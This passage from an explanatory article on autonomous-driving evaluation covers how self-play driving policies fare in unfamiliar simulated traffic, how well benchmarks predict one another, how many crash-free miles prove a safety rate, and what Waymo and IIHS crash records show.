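| A rule-based car-following model | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| A model that imitates recorded traffic | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| A mixture of aggressive, normal and cautious learned drivers | 5.0% | 2.1% |
| Replayed recordings | 21.2% | 9.5% |

In the busy scenes, replacing the familiar traffic with rule-based cars raised the number of collisions from 5 to 40. The collision count for replayed recordings is harder to interpret because replayed cars can't yield as real drivers would, so some of those collisions may be artificial. The other unfamiliar traffic did react, and in the busy scenes it still led to eight to ten times as many collisions as the familiar traffic.

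Longer training did not solve the problem. Across versions saved during a run of 100 billion steps, counted over all cars, the collision rate in rule-based traffic stayed about ten times the rate in familiar traffic, with no steady improvement. A more detailed reward, which included comfort and lane-keeping, produced a larger gap. Neither reward had a time-to-collision penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would have helped.

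The collision rate should also be read alongside a measure of progress. In the busy scenes with rule-based traffic, the rule-based PDM planner had an at-fault collision in 1.7 per cent of scenes but reached its destination in only 25 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the self-play policy.

More varied training traffic may help. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated car its own random reward weights, so that the policy trained among cautious and aggressive drivers. They then taught a camera-based policy to imitate it and adapted that policy to real images. In HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator, the camera-based policy averaged a driving score of 38.5, against 35.7 for the same type of planner trained on human driving, but at the hardest level it scored lower, 21.6 against 32.5. The two planners' whole training methods differed,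 so the comparison does not isolate the effect of varied traffic. In the busy scenes with rule-based traffic, Distelzweig and colleagues' normal driver, which also trained among varied styles, did little better than the self-play policy in the table.

Such tests take fairly little computing time. BehaviorBench takes less than two seconds per scene on one processor core, or about half an hour for 1,000 scenes, while nuPlan takes 27 seconds per scene.

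### A second benchmark

A policy can also adapt to one simulator or one selection of scenes. Changing only how a simulator executes the plans turned the gains of three audited policies into losses. The choice of scenes can change how policies rank. On nuPlan's standard scenes, the PDM planner scored 92 and Distelzweig and colleagues' self-play policy scored 67. On interPlan, a set of 80 harder scenes, the two were almost level at 41.7 and 42.1. In the busy scenes with rule-based traffic, the self-play policy led 45 to 24.

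In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined how well NAVSIM predicts results on Bench2Drive. Bench2Drive makes a policy drive 220 short routes in CARLA among cars that react to it, rather than scoring single plans as NAVSIM does. The researchers found eight policies with results on both benchmarks. The table gives the rank correlation between each NAVSIM result and Bench2Drive's driving score.

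| NAVSIM result | Rank correlation with the driving score |
|---|---|
| PDM Score | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.71 |
| TTC | 0.59 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.45 |

The PDM Score and the driving score rank only 3 of the 28 pairs of policies differently. An older method, which scores a plan by its distance from the path a human driver took, had no detectable relation to the driving score.

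The figures for the individual parts are less certain. With eight policies, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.74 to be statistically significant, so chance could explain the last three rows. SafeDrive alone also has a large influence. It had the best TTC and collision results on NAVSIM but came fifth on Bench2Drive, and without it the TTC correlation would be 0.79. Wang and colleagues attribute its low rank to penalties for driving too slowly, but that explanation is doubtful because the version of the driving score they used excludes slow driving and reports it separately.

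The strong correlation is also weak evidence about safety, because the driving score depends heavily on progress. It multiplies the percentage of the route completed by 0.6 for each collision with another vehicle. A car that finishes its route after one such collision therefore scores 60, more than the 50 given to a car that stops halfway without an infraction. Wang and colleagues found that progress multiplied by road-keeping, with no TTC or collision term, predicts the driving score as well as the full PDM Score does. A designer should therefore compare collisions in each simulator separately from the total scores.

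The eight policies also came from different teams and used different networks and sensors. A correlation across such a group doesn't show that the two benchmarks will still agree after somebody trains a policy to score higher on one of them. Even without such training, repeated runs of the same policy on Bench2Drive can differ by about 5 points.

### How far a policy must drive without a crash

None of these simulator tests measures how often a policy crashes on real roads. Counting those crashes takes a great deal of driving, and a simple calculation shows how much. If crashes occur independently at a rate of r per km, the chance of having none in N km is

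P(no crashes) = e^(−rN)

This chance is 5 per cent when rN equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. If a fleet has driven N km without a crash, we can therefore rule out any rate above about 3/N with 95 per cent confidence. For example, ten million km without a crash rules out rates above about 0.3 crashes per million km.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports no crash with a serious injury or death in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta up to June 2026. Its human benchmarks come from police records and traffic estimates for the same areas. The rates in the table are per million miles.

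| City | Miles driven | Upper bound (3/N) | Human benchmark | Crashes expected at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 | 10 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 | 3.6 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 | 1.9 |

Waymo lists the reduction as 100 per cent in all three cities, but the evidence is much stronger in some than in others. In Los Angeles the upper bound is far below the human rate. In Atlanta, a fleet that crashed as often as people do would still have a 15 per cent chance of recording no crashes. Austin is borderline because the one-sided limit given by the rule of 3/N is below the human benchmark, while a two-sided 95 per cent interval extends to about 3.7/N, or 0.18, which is just above it.

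Deaths are rarer still. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, give the American rate for 2024 as 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 250 million miles (400 million km) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. A single fatal crash would raise the upper bound on the fleet's rate from 3/N to about 4.7/N, where N is the number of miles driven, and the fleet would then need nearly 400 million miles.

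Detecting an improvement from one policy to the next is harder than beating a poor benchmark. The fleet in the earlier example would need 60 million crash-free km to show that its rate was below the old rate of 0.05 per million km. At its new rate of 0.026, it has a 21 per cent chance of driving that far without a crash. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement, it would have to drive roughly 400 million km, even if the old rate were known exactly. That is almost as far as Waymo's driverless record of 271 million miles (436 million km), which covers successive versions of its software rather than one policy.

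### Crash records of driverless fleets

Over those 271 million miles, Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, and 82 per cent fewer with any injury. The reduction varied greatly by type of crash.

| Crashes with any injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
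| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| All types | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about 17 per cent of the expected total but 48 per cent of Waymo's. Because the mix of crash types differs so much, an overall ratio of crashes to conflicts from human traffic would be unreliable for Waymo. If rear-end events dominated Waymo's conflicts, as they did in the federal simulations of junctions in British Columbia, the total number of conflicts would mostly reflect the type of crash that fell least.

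Waymo calculated these figures itself, although it published the data behind them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, made an independent comparison for 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports that operators must file after even minor contact, judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and compared those with police records of human drivers in the same areas. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers.

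The IIHS result is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, so the figures for individual cities are uncertain. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports crash rates 76 per cent lower than those of human drivers in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often. A reward based on TTC to the vehicle ahead would cover only the first kind of crash.

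*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crash types between automated vehicles and human drivers, which requires no mileage data and so can include operators other than Waymo. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for automated vehicles as for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. The ranges reflect different rules for which minor crashes to include. A language model classified the crashes from the operators' descriptions, and Jang could not directly check its accuracy for turning crashes.

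In the more serious rear-end crashes, Jang estimated that driverless cars were the striking vehicle 0.12 times as often as they were the struck one, compared with a ratio of 1 for human drivers. The IIHS reductions imply a similar ratio of 0.15 (0.09 divided by 0.60). But the ratio measures how rarely driverless cars hit others only if they are hit as often per mile as human drivers are. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, doubt that any type of crash can serve as this kind of baseline for automated cars, and cite evidence that these cars' rear-end crashes arise differently. Jang acknowledges that abrupt braking could distort the ratio but found no sign of it in the data.

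All of these studies count crashes. No published study appears to relate a driverless fleet's conflicts to its own crashes, so there is no public evidence of the ratio between them or of whether it stays constant when the software changes. The data probably exist, because the cars' sensors record how surrounding traffic moves. An operator could show whether the ratio stays constant by publishing conflicts and crashes of each type for successive versions of its software. However, according to Scanlon and colleagues, by December 2025 only one company had published enough data for a rigorous analysis of even crash rates.

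The fleet results also can't show that conflict rewards make driving safer, because they compare human drivers with whole systems, including sensors, maps and the choice of roads, and don't isolate the effect of any part of the training.

### Where a conflict measure still helps

A conflict measure can give early warning of a problem. A fleet that averages 1,000 conflicts and 0.05 crashes per million km should have about 100 conflicts in 100,000 km, but only a 1-in-200 chance of a crash. If the count rose to 150 after a software update, the increase would be very unlikely to be due to chance, and the operator could investigate before anyone was hurt. A fall to 50 would be less informative if the update had trained the policy to avoid conflicts.

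A designer can also use a conflict measure as a constraint, which rejects dangerous actions but gives no reward for being safer than the limit requires. Distelzweig and colleagues did something similar with a hybrid of the rule-based PDM planner and their self-play policy. The hybrid follows PDM whenever PDM finds an acceptable path. Otherwise, it takes the learned policy's eight most likely actions and projects each of them one second ahead, assuming that other vehicles keep their present speed. An action that leads to a collision within that second scores zero, which is close to requiring a TTC of at least 1 second.

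In the busy scenes with rule-based traffic, the hybrid had at-fault collisions in 0.8 per cent of cases and the learned policy alone in 4.0 per cent. With replayed traffic, the rates were 11.5 and 21.2 per cent. The rule-based planner accounts for some of this improvement, so the effect of the one-second check alone is unknown. The hybrid scored worse in busy scenes when it projected further ahead. The team attributes this to the forecast, which leaves out other drivers' reactions and so makes the car too cautious.

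Used alongside other checks, a conflict measure can reveal a problem that they miss. A designer might accept a new policy only if it has fewer collisions in unfamiliar traffic and worsens neither headway nor the TTC of the driver behind. It helps to set these criteria before seeing the results, because afterwards the designer can pick ones that the policy already meets.

A conflict measure can also help choose the test scenes. Distelzweig and colleagues selected their busy scenes partly by how long the recorded car's TTC stayed below 3 seconds. This is not circular, because the recorded cars had human drivers.
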